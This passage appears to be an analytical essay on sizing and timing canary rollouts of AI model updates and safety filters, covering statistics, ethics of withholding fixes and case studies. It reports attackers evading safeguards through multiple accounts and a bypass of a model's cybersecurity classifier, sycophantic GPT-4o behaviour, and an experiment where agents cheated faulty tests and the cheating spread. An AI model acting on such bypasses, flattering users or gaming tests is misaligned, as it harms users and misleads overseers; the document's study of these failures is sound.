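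Quality can fall in the same places. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 93% to 56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

Users can also leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If they move to a service without the filter, the developer loses customers and the filter prevents less harm.

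A filter's trigger rate can fall without the filter becoming more accurate. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, but according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*, this was partly because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A team comparing two filters should therefore grade both on the same requests and by the same rules.

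### New failures

A fix can also break something unrelated to the harm it targets. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. It was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer for inspecting requests. TechInformed reports that a second change, to an internal testing tool, then caused a 25-minute outage affecting about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

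Rare but severe failures don't fit the normal prior, but the formula still works if τL is replaced by the average loss avoided. Suppose a fix has a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit a minute and a 1% chance of losing 50 a minute. The expected gain is 0.49 a minute and the average loss avoided is 0.5. If deployment could not be reversed, a perfectly informative canary could therefore justify waiting 45 days out of 90.

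If the team can withdraw the fix in 25 minutes, a failure causes a loss of 1,250 units, or 12.5 when weighted by the chance of failure. A small canary that reveals the failure immediately is then worth a delay of up to about 13 minutes. Even in an emergency, a team should therefore spend a few minutes checking for crashes. The check should cover every accompanying change, including changes to internal tools.

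### How many conversations reveal the damage

Some fixes retrain the model, so the team can't tell which refusals the fix caused and has to compare the overall refusal rate with the incumbent's. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ with the conventional error rates, it needs about

[1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(p₁ − p₀)²

conversations on the new version. If the incumbent refuses 1% of conversations for all reasons, a rise of 0.38 points takes about 5,900 conversations to detect and a rise of 0.05 points takes about 315,000. With m/τ at 2, the longest justified wait is 9 hours, during which a canary with 10% of traffic handles about 63,000 conversations. That is enough to detect the larger rise but far too few for the smaller one. Missing the smaller rise matters less, because it would cost only a small part of the fix's benefit.

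Harm to a small group is easy to miss in the average. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is about expert chemistry, and the fix raises refusals in those from 1% to 26%. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.025 percentage points, which would take about 1.25 million conversations to detect. If the team looks at the chemistry conversations separately, it needs only about a dozen, which a canary of 12,000 conversations would include. Before deploying, the team should list the groups the fix is most likely to harm, and track each one from the start.

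A separate filter is easier to measure because the team can count its flags directly. About 384 flags are enough to estimate the flag rate to within 10%. At a rate of 0.05%, collecting that many takes 768,000 conversations, or 11 hours of the running example's full traffic if the filter runs in shadow mode. People or another model can then grade the flagged conversations to see how many were harmless.

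Testing a filter on stored conversations gives a rougher estimate of its refusal rate within minutes. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three earlier systems on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1%. The actual rates on live traffic were 0.036% to 0.073%, so the estimates from WildChat were 1.4 to 2.8 times too high. In an emergency, that is accurate enough to rule out a filter that would refuse 5% of requests.

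### Attackers

A canary of ordinary users provides little evidence about a fix meant to stop attackers. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is an attempt to get around the safeguards, a canary of 352,000 conversations includes three or four attempts. Even if the fix blocks all four, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

Attackers can also avoid the fix during a partial rollout. If a share f of accounts has the fix, an attacker with k randomly assigned accounts has a 1 − fᵏ chance of finding at least one without it. With 90% of accounts protected, an attacker with ten accounts has a 65% chance. Protection against determined attackers therefore arrives mostly at the end of the rollout, when the last unprotected accounts get the fix, so the average share of users without the fix understates the protection lost in a slow ramp.

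Red-teaming is a better source of evidence, because the testers try to defeat the fix. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on Anthropic's earlier system, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the system that Cunningham and colleagues proposed for production. The improvement is probably real, but at the old rate the red-teamers would still have had a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The results also depend on who does the testing. For an intermediate version, participants in the paid programme found no single technique that defeated the filter on every test question, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

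Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone three days after launch. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The developers had already studied that technique, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques attackers might invent in response.

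Anthropic also described the bypass as minor, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores a bypass on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The same bypass can become less serious over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model that could find the well-known Log4Shell flaw would have been dangerous in 2021 but would give attackers nothing new today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

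The horizon H is shorter if attackers will find a way around the fix or other tools will offer the same help. If either will happen within ten days, H is 10, and the longest justified wait at m/τ = 1 drops from 6.9 days to 18 hours.

Hiding a fix from attackers can speed its release, but it also makes errors harder to find. A team that deploys quickly relies on users' reports to find its errors, and users can't report a restriction they don't know about. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 launched with an unannounced restriction on using it to develop other advanced language models, and Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic explained, as quoted in Willison (2026), that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and faster to release. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction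 visible and apologised.

### Choosing an emergency rollout

Deploying at once and monitoring is the best choice when the team is fairly sure of the fix and can withdraw it quickly, especially when the harm is severe or comes from attackers. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately once it confirms a bypass in the most severe class. The first version can be crude, as Fable 5's biology filter was. Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, to allow more harmless uses. A temporary restriction may stay in place because nobody has a deadline for narrowing it, so the team should set one when it deploys.

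Running in shadow suits a separate filter whose main risk is refusing too much. In the running example, 11 hours in shadow would allow about 14 preventable events. That is reasonable if the team fears a refusal rate of several percent and can't check it using stored conversations. A month in shadow, as in Cunningham and colleagues' test, is far too long if users have no other protection. It makes more sense when an older filter is already working, because the delay then allows only the additional harm that the new filter would have prevented. Shadow running can't show how attackers will respond to the new filter, because the filter doesn't yet act on their requests.

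If the harm is concentrated, the team can protect the worst-affected group first. Suppose a tenth of users would receive 80% of the fix's expected gain, as might happen with a filter for users who show signs of a mental-health crisis. If they get the fix immediately, the longest justified wait for everyone else rises from 6.9 days to about 26, at m/τ = 1. Most users then avoid any new mistakes until the team has learned more. However, the team must be able to identify the group, and results from people in crisis may not predict how the filter treats everyone else. The team can also exempt the people whom the fix would hurt most. For example, Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

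Rolling back to an older version is best when a recent release introduced the harm. The team knows the older version's record, so it can predict the effect of switching with much less uncertainty than the effect of a new fix. But rolling back loses whatever the new release improved, and it may be slow. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt overnight to reduce the harm while it prepared a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A rollback doesn't help if the older version has the same weakness. A partial rollback can still help, as when Fable 5 sends only the risky requests to an older model that would be less useful to an attacker.

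### The fairness of withholding a fix

A 1% canary of a safety fix leaves the other 99% of users as a comparison group without a probable protection. Medical researchers have argued for decades about when that is acceptable. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describes Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz's distinction between collective ethics, which aims for the greatest total benefit to the group, and individual ethics, which requires giving each person the best available treatment when they need it.

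The maximum-wait formula is based entirely on collective ethics. It allows up to 6.9 days of avoidable harm if better decisions afterwards make up for it, even though the people harmed in the first week may gain nothing from those decisions.

Doctors who run trials usually answer this objection by appealing to equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. In Charles Fried's version, the individual investigator must have no preference. A team that puts the chance that its fix is harmful at 2.3% clearly fails that test. Benjamin Freedman's version requires only that the expert community be undecided, so a trial can be ethical even if the doctor running it prefers one treatment. A safety team could meet this standard if competent reviewers disagreed about whether the filter would refuse too many people. Some of those reviewers should come from outside the company,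 because its staff may have commercial reasons to conclude that the question is undecided.

Chatbot users have no doctor, so it is less obvious who owes them this duty. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* considers trials that randomise whole groups of people, such as communities, and may involve no physicians. It argues that equipoise still applies because research subjects trust the state. A company that asks people to confide in its chatbot arguably takes on a similar duty.

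A gradual ramp reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It resembles trials that shift patients towards the better treatment as results arrive. Sim objects that these trials still give some patients the treatment that looks worse on the evidence, and quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who demanded that once the evidence is strong enough to change the odds of assignment, the next patient should get the better treatment with certainty. Late participants also do better than early ones. The reply that medical progress always treats later patients better is weaker here, because a release team decides who waits, whereas nobody, as Sim points out, decides when patients fall ill.

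Royall's demand is harder to apply to a filter than to a drug, because a drug's benefits and side effects usually fall on the same patient. A filter that protects a user in crisis may also refuse a nurse's question about overdoses, so doing what is best for each person would mean giving the filter to the user in crisis but not to the nurse. Individual ethics is therefore a reason to target the fix precisely or protect the worst-affected group first, but it does not show that everyone should have the filter at once.

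Sometimes the team needs no comparison group. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* examines whether the histories of people who fell ill before a treatment existed could replace a placebo group. If the filter cuts harmful events from 50 a day to 20, the drop is 3.6 times what chance would typically produce, and comparing one day before deployment with one day after would reveal it. Smaller effects are harder to separate from ordinary changes in what users ask, which Williams and colleagues found can be large even within a single deployment.

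If those smaller effects matter, the team can reverse the usual proportions, giving the fix to 99% of users and keeping 1% on the old version for comparison. In the running example, this holdout would suffer about one preventable event every three days, compared with 30 a day when almost everyone waits. That may be acceptable for harms such as bad advice about refunds, but it is much harder to defend when someone could die. If the fix is meant to stop attackers, a holdout would also leave the flaw open to them.

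## Canary results that mislead however many users are tested

The calculations so far assume that a canary measures what the team cares about, so testing more users always brings the estimate closer to the truth. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released several changes that made their products worse even though the test results had looked acceptable. A larger canary would have prevented only some of these mistakes.

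### The GPT-4o update that users liked

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. OpenAI ran an A/B test of the few candidates that scored best for intelligence and safety, and a version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI's account is milder, saying that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company's launch process included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI chose HH based on the A/B results.

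The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back overnight and paying users were due to follow on 29 April.

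Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read an AI's response to a hypothetical dispute, and in the other they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. But they were also less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in the hypothetical case and 10% in the real one. Eight hundred people were enough to establish the preference, and a larger A/B test would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. The harm showed up only because participants were also asked about repairing the conflict.

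OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used those ratings as one of the measures for judging the A/B test. Training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever earns high ratings, including flattery, so a rise in ratings is weaker evidence of quality for such a model than for one that never trained on them. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

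A larger test might have included more of the outspoken users who complained after the launch. Their complaints would have helped only if OpenAI had read them and given them more weight than the average results. It might not have done so, since it had already overruled its own testers.

The version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A canary compares the new version with the current one, so it can't show that both are bad.

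### Three infrastructure faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers and software lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made this fault far more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault, a misconfiguration introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third arose when a rewrite of the code that picks each word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely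 word.

The routing fault affected users very unevenly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the same people were affected repeatedly. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI less than 0.0004%. A canary of 352,000 requests on Vertex AI would have included fewer than two affected requests on average.

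Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules kept engineers from examining conversations that users had not reported. User reports described different symptoms on different platforms. More than a month after the routing fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found two faults and was still investigating.

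A larger canary could have caught the routing fault in principle, but only a very large one. Suppose a misrouted request was 10 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.08 points. Using the conventional formula with s at 0.5, detecting that drop takes

7.84 × 0.25/0.0008² = 3.1 million requests.

At the peak of 16%, the drop would be 1.6 points and 7,700 requests would be enough. But a canary of the 5 August change would have ended long before the second change made the fault common. The compiler bug was even harder to test for, because it appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). A lightly loaded canary server might never have triggered it.

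Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the live service. Continuous checks suit this kind of fault better than a larger canary does, because they continue after the test ends.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
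|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Because the changes affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

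Lowering the reasoning effort was more an error of judgement than of measurement. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits, and the company thought the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed. More data on the same two measures would not have changed the decision, because the company had undervalued intelligence. Usage data could also have misled it, since most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the option to change it more visible.

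The bug erased reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. A ten-minute canary of newly started sessions could not have included any affected sessions, however many users it covered. Anthropic's staff missed the bug partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of their sessions.

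Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions from the instruction to keep answers short. After the complaints, Anthropic removed the prompt's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. With an incumbent that succeeds half the time, detecting that drop takes about 2,200 tasks if 3% means percentage points, or 8,700 if it means 3% of the success rate. A modest canary of live coding tasks would therefore have been large enough, provided that Anthropic had measured whether the code worked.

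InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but it is consistent with the symptoms she found. The sample was tiny compared with Anthropic's traffic, but it recorded how the model worked as well as whether users were satisfied.

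Anthropic has promised broader evaluations, soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. A soak period limits a change to a small group of users long enough for slow faults to appear. A soak period would have helped with the erased reasoning, and a gradual rollout might have caught the damage from the shorter answers. Neither measure corrects a wrong judgment about how much an outcome matters.

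### What unlimited data are worth when the measure is imperfect

Suppose the release team wants to resolve more requests but decides whether to deploy based on users' ratings. Some releases improve ratings more than they improve the number of resolved requests, and others do the opposite. Let ρ be the correlation, across possible releases, between the true effect on ratings and the true effect on resolved requests. Both effects have normal prior distributions with mean zero.

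If a release's effect on ratings is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of its effect on resolved requests is only ρ standard deviations above average. The posterior mean for resolved requests therefore varies ρ times as much as it would if the canary measured them directly, and the value of the test per remaining conversation becomes

V(n) = 0.4 × ρ × τ × √(n/(n + k)),

where k now comes from the noise and prior spread of the ratings. As n grows, the square root approaches 1 and V(n) approaches ρ × 0.4τ. Since perfect information is worth 0.4τ, unlimited ratings give only a fraction ρ of its value.

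*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) separates the same two factors. It defines the quality of a proxy (a measure that stands in for the one that matters) as the correlation between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true long-term effect. This equals ρ, the correlation between the true effects on the two measures, divided by √(1 + noise variance/prior variance). A larger test reduces the noise but doesn't change ρ.

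The canary's size, n, should maximise (N − n) × V(n). Multiplying this expression by a positive constant doesn't change which n maximises it, so the best size is the same for every positive ρ. If k is again 2,500 and the horizon is 100 million conversations, the best size is still 352,000 conversations.

| ρ | Share of attainable gain at the best size | Chance of choosing the worse version with unlimited data |
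|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| −0.3 | −30% | 60% |

The last row is for a team that doesn't know ρ is negative and releases whatever users rate higher. Such a team does more harm with a larger canary. It loses 16% of the attainable gain with 1,000 conversations and 30% with 352,000, because noise in the smaller canary often prevents it from following the ratings.

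The losses also accumulate. At a ρ of −0.3, each decision lowers the success rate by an average of 0.12 points, so six decisions in a year lower it by about 0.7 points. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this process to reinforcement learning, because accepting only the updates that raise retention works like a training step that rewards retention, even if nobody trains the model to retain users. Each canary compares a version only with its immediate predecessor, so a team that suspects this drift should sometimes compare the current model with one from a year ago.

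When m isn't zero, halving ρ has the same effect on the best size as doubling the distance between m and zero, because the ratings are less able to change the team's mind. For an expected loss of one point, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the best size from 165,000 conversations to 53,500. For an expected gain of one point, it raises the best size from 600,000 to 887,000, but neither adjustment makes up for the information that the ratings lack.

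### Seeing the true outcome as well

A team can sometimes measure the true outcome during the canary, but with so much noise that it prefers a proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies this case at Netflix. The true outcome there is plays, and the proxy is clicks, which respond more visibly to product changes.

In Chou's simulations, a team that decides by the proxy alone gets more false positives as its tests grow. Even a release with no effect on the true outcome usually has some effect on the proxy, and a large enough test will detect that effect. With unlimited data, half of such releases would show a significant improvement in the proxy, since it is as likely to rise as to fall.

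Chou therefore combines the two estimates, giving plays, the true outcome, more weight in larger tests. The weights come from 15 past Netflix experiments that tested 50 new versions in total. With 5 million users per group, the best weights are 52% for clicks and 48% for plays. Below about 2 million, clicks get all the weight, and at 25 million, plays get about 90%. Clicks are a good proxy, and deciding by clicks alone would have produced larger gains than deciding by plays alone at every test size Netflix used.

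Chou recommends larger tests when the proxy is poorer. This is consistent with the previous result because the extra users now improve the estimate of the true outcome. Suppose the true outcome is much noisier than ratings, with a k of 250,000, a hundred times theirs. The best canary has about 3.4 million conversations if the ratings are useless, and the best size falls towards 352,000 as the ratings become more informative. Using the true outcome alone, the larger canary captures 93% of the attainable gain, compared with 50% for ratings with a ρ of 0.5.

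### Early users and slow harms

People who appear early in a test often differ from those who come later. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and two thirds of them are heavy users.

The direction of the error depends on who benefits. If a new version raises the success rate by 2 points for heavy users and lowers it by 2 points for light users, the average change over all 200 people is zero, but a one-day test that counts each person once would show a gain of 0.67 points. Testing a million users would not reduce this error, but running the test for a week would cut it to about 0.01 points. Wang and colleagues find that when many people visit very rarely, doubling the test's length only halves the error. They also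 propose a correction that recalculates the estimate with each day left out in turn, to work out how the error shrinks as the test gets longer. In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about −0.002. When the effect also faded as the novelty wore off, an error of 0.013 remained.

The running example avoids this error because it counts conversations, and heavy users supply the same share of them before and after the launch. Volunteers are a harder problem because they may be unusually keen on new features. OpenAI has said it will sometimes add an opt-in test before launch. Volunteers' complaints are useful, but their average rating is a poor guide to everyone else's, and attackers are even less likely to be represented.

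Some harms appear only after weeks of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of one model that were more or less inclined to act like a friend. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had a single conversation. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, that advantage had shrunk by 62%. People also grew sadder about ending the conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health.

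A one-day canary of such a model would therefore overstate its appeal and miss the growing attachment. Asking users how helpful the model was would have been more useful than adding users, because people rated the friendlier versions as no more helpful than the others, and those ratings stayed stable over the month. Helpfulness ratings don't fully solve the problem, though, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated flattering answers higher in quality.

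A month-long canary is too short to detect harms that take a year to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study can't establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial, and 63% of the participants dropped out, although the researchers tried to correct for that. A year is six release cycles in the running example, so a team can't wait for this outcome before each launch. It can instead keep a small group on an older version for months, if that is safe, and use the results to learn which early signs predict later harm.

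Frequent use may be a misleading sign of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people through a month of daily use, and that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but a team that counts daily return visits as a success should still check whether any increase comes from people who already spend hours a day with the model.

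### Users and agents who influence one another

On a social network, people post more when their friends do. A feature that makes some users post more therefore also affects people who don't have it, and the difference between the two groups leaves out this effect.

*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* calculates how much of a feature's launch effect a test misses. Suppose each extra post leads the author's friends to write half a post more in total, their friends a quarter, and so on. A full launch then produces a total of 2 extra posts (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) for every one that the feature causes directly. The test measures about 1, or half the launch effect. If each round is 0.9 times the one before, the full launch produces 10 and the test measures about a tenth of the effect. These shares are the same whether 1% or 50% of users have the feature.

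The error makes both gains and losses look smaller than they are. If the spread only enlarges the direct effect, the measured sign is still right. A team that releases any improvement would then decide correctly, but one that weighs a small measured harm against another benefit might not. The sign can also be wrong when the harm falls on other people, such as victims of fraud.

One remedy is to assign whole groups of connected users to the same version, so that people in the canary mostly influence one another. This requires more users because of the design effect. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) suggests also comparing the stages of a ramp. If effects spread between users in a roughly linear way, average activity across all users rises in a straight line with the share who have the feature, so the difference between an early stage and a late one indicates what a full launch would do. The method assumes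 that nothing else changes between the stages, and its estimate can still be far off if the team never gives the feature to more than a small share of users.

AI agents can influence one another too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. With one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when the record of their teammates' work included a cheat marked as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

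A small canary would rarely put such agents together. If 1% of agents run the new version and each sees six others at random, only 6% of the new agents see another new agent, compared with all of them after a full launch. Giving the new version to whole teams of agents from the start would avoid this problem. The severity of the danger depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

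### Small groups and overlapping changes

A fault confined to a small group makes a release look safer than it is. As with a safety fix, the remedy is to track that group separately. In the routing example, comparing only the misrouted requests with normal ones would have required about 200 misrouted requests. Finding that many would have taken about 25,000 requests in total, compared with the 3.1 million needed without the split.

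But the team has to know how to split the results. From the start, it can track them separately for every hardware platform, model, language and type of customer, and by simple technical facts such as whether a session has been idle. With hundreds of groups, some will look bad by chance, so unless the harm is serious, a warning in one group should lead to a second test or a closer look at its conversations before a rollback.

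Canary results can mislead in either direction when several changes overlap. Suppose two changes each raise the success rate by 0.5 points alone, but a conflict between them removes 2 points when they are combined. Both pass their separate canaries, but together they lower the success rate by 1 point. OpenAI suspects something similar happened in the GPT-4o update, which combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial.

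The remedy is to test the changes together. A team can divide its test users equally among four groups, with neither change, one, the other, or both. This design measures each change's average effect as precisely as a test of that change alone would, because every user counts towards both comparisons. Measuring the conflict between the changes as precisely takes four times as many users, because its estimate has four times the variance. A team that only wants to know whether to release the bundle can compare it with the incumbent, as OpenAI did. That comparison reveals conflicts only in what the team measures, and OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy.

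Random assignment also makes it easier to trace a decline to its cause. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code reached users on separate schedules, so any of several changes could have caused a user's complaint. If the company had assigned each change to a random share of users, comparing complaint rates between the groups would have shown which changes were responsible.

### When to pay for a better measure

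At the best canary size for 100 million conversations, sampling error and testing time together reduce the value a measure could provide by only 0.7%. If ρ is 0.5, raising it to 0.504 is worth more than eliminating that loss. A team with a long horizon and a doubtful measure should therefore spend its money on improving the measure.

Suppose experts charge $5 a conversation to judge whether a request was really resolved, and their judgements have a ρ of 0.9. If k is again 2,500, about 1,100 expert judgements are worth as much as unlimited ratings with a ρ of 0.5. Having an AI grade 4 million conversations at 1 cent each would cost $40,000. For the same amount, the team could buy 8,000 expert judgements and capture 78% of the attainable gain, compared with 50% for the ratings. The difference is about 114,000 resolved requests.

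Ratings, the cheaper measure, can be better than expert judgements when the horizon is short. With a horizon of 10,000 conversations and a canary of 2,100, ratings of every conversation capture 27% of the attainable gain, while 200 expert judgements capture 19%. Tripuraneni and colleagues likewise conclude that precise measures are generally better for small tests and that measures closest to the real goal are better for large ones.

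A team seldom knows ρ well enough to make these comparisons exactly. If it measured five past releases almost perfectly and found a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for ρ would run from −0.3 to 0.99. Even with 20 releases, it would run from 0.55 to 0.92. Noisy measurements make ρ harder still to estimate. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) draws on a company archive in which short-term profit, the most important outcome, was the least reliably measured of 70 metrics. Part of the observed correlation between two metrics also comes from chance differences in the same users' behaviour, so a proxy can seem to predict profit when it doesn't. Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past experiments to separate real effects from noise, far more than the number of releases an AI developer has.

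A team must therefore rely partly on judgement about how its current measure could go wrong when deciding whether to add a new one. At OpenAI, the expert testers had already given a reason for doubt. A sycophancy test would also have been easy to run, because it needs only stored questions, not live users. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and asked 11 AI models for their opinion. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. A team could run the same questions through the incumbent and the new version, or add sycophancy to the behaviours it grades in a Deployment Simulation, before deciding whether to start a canary.
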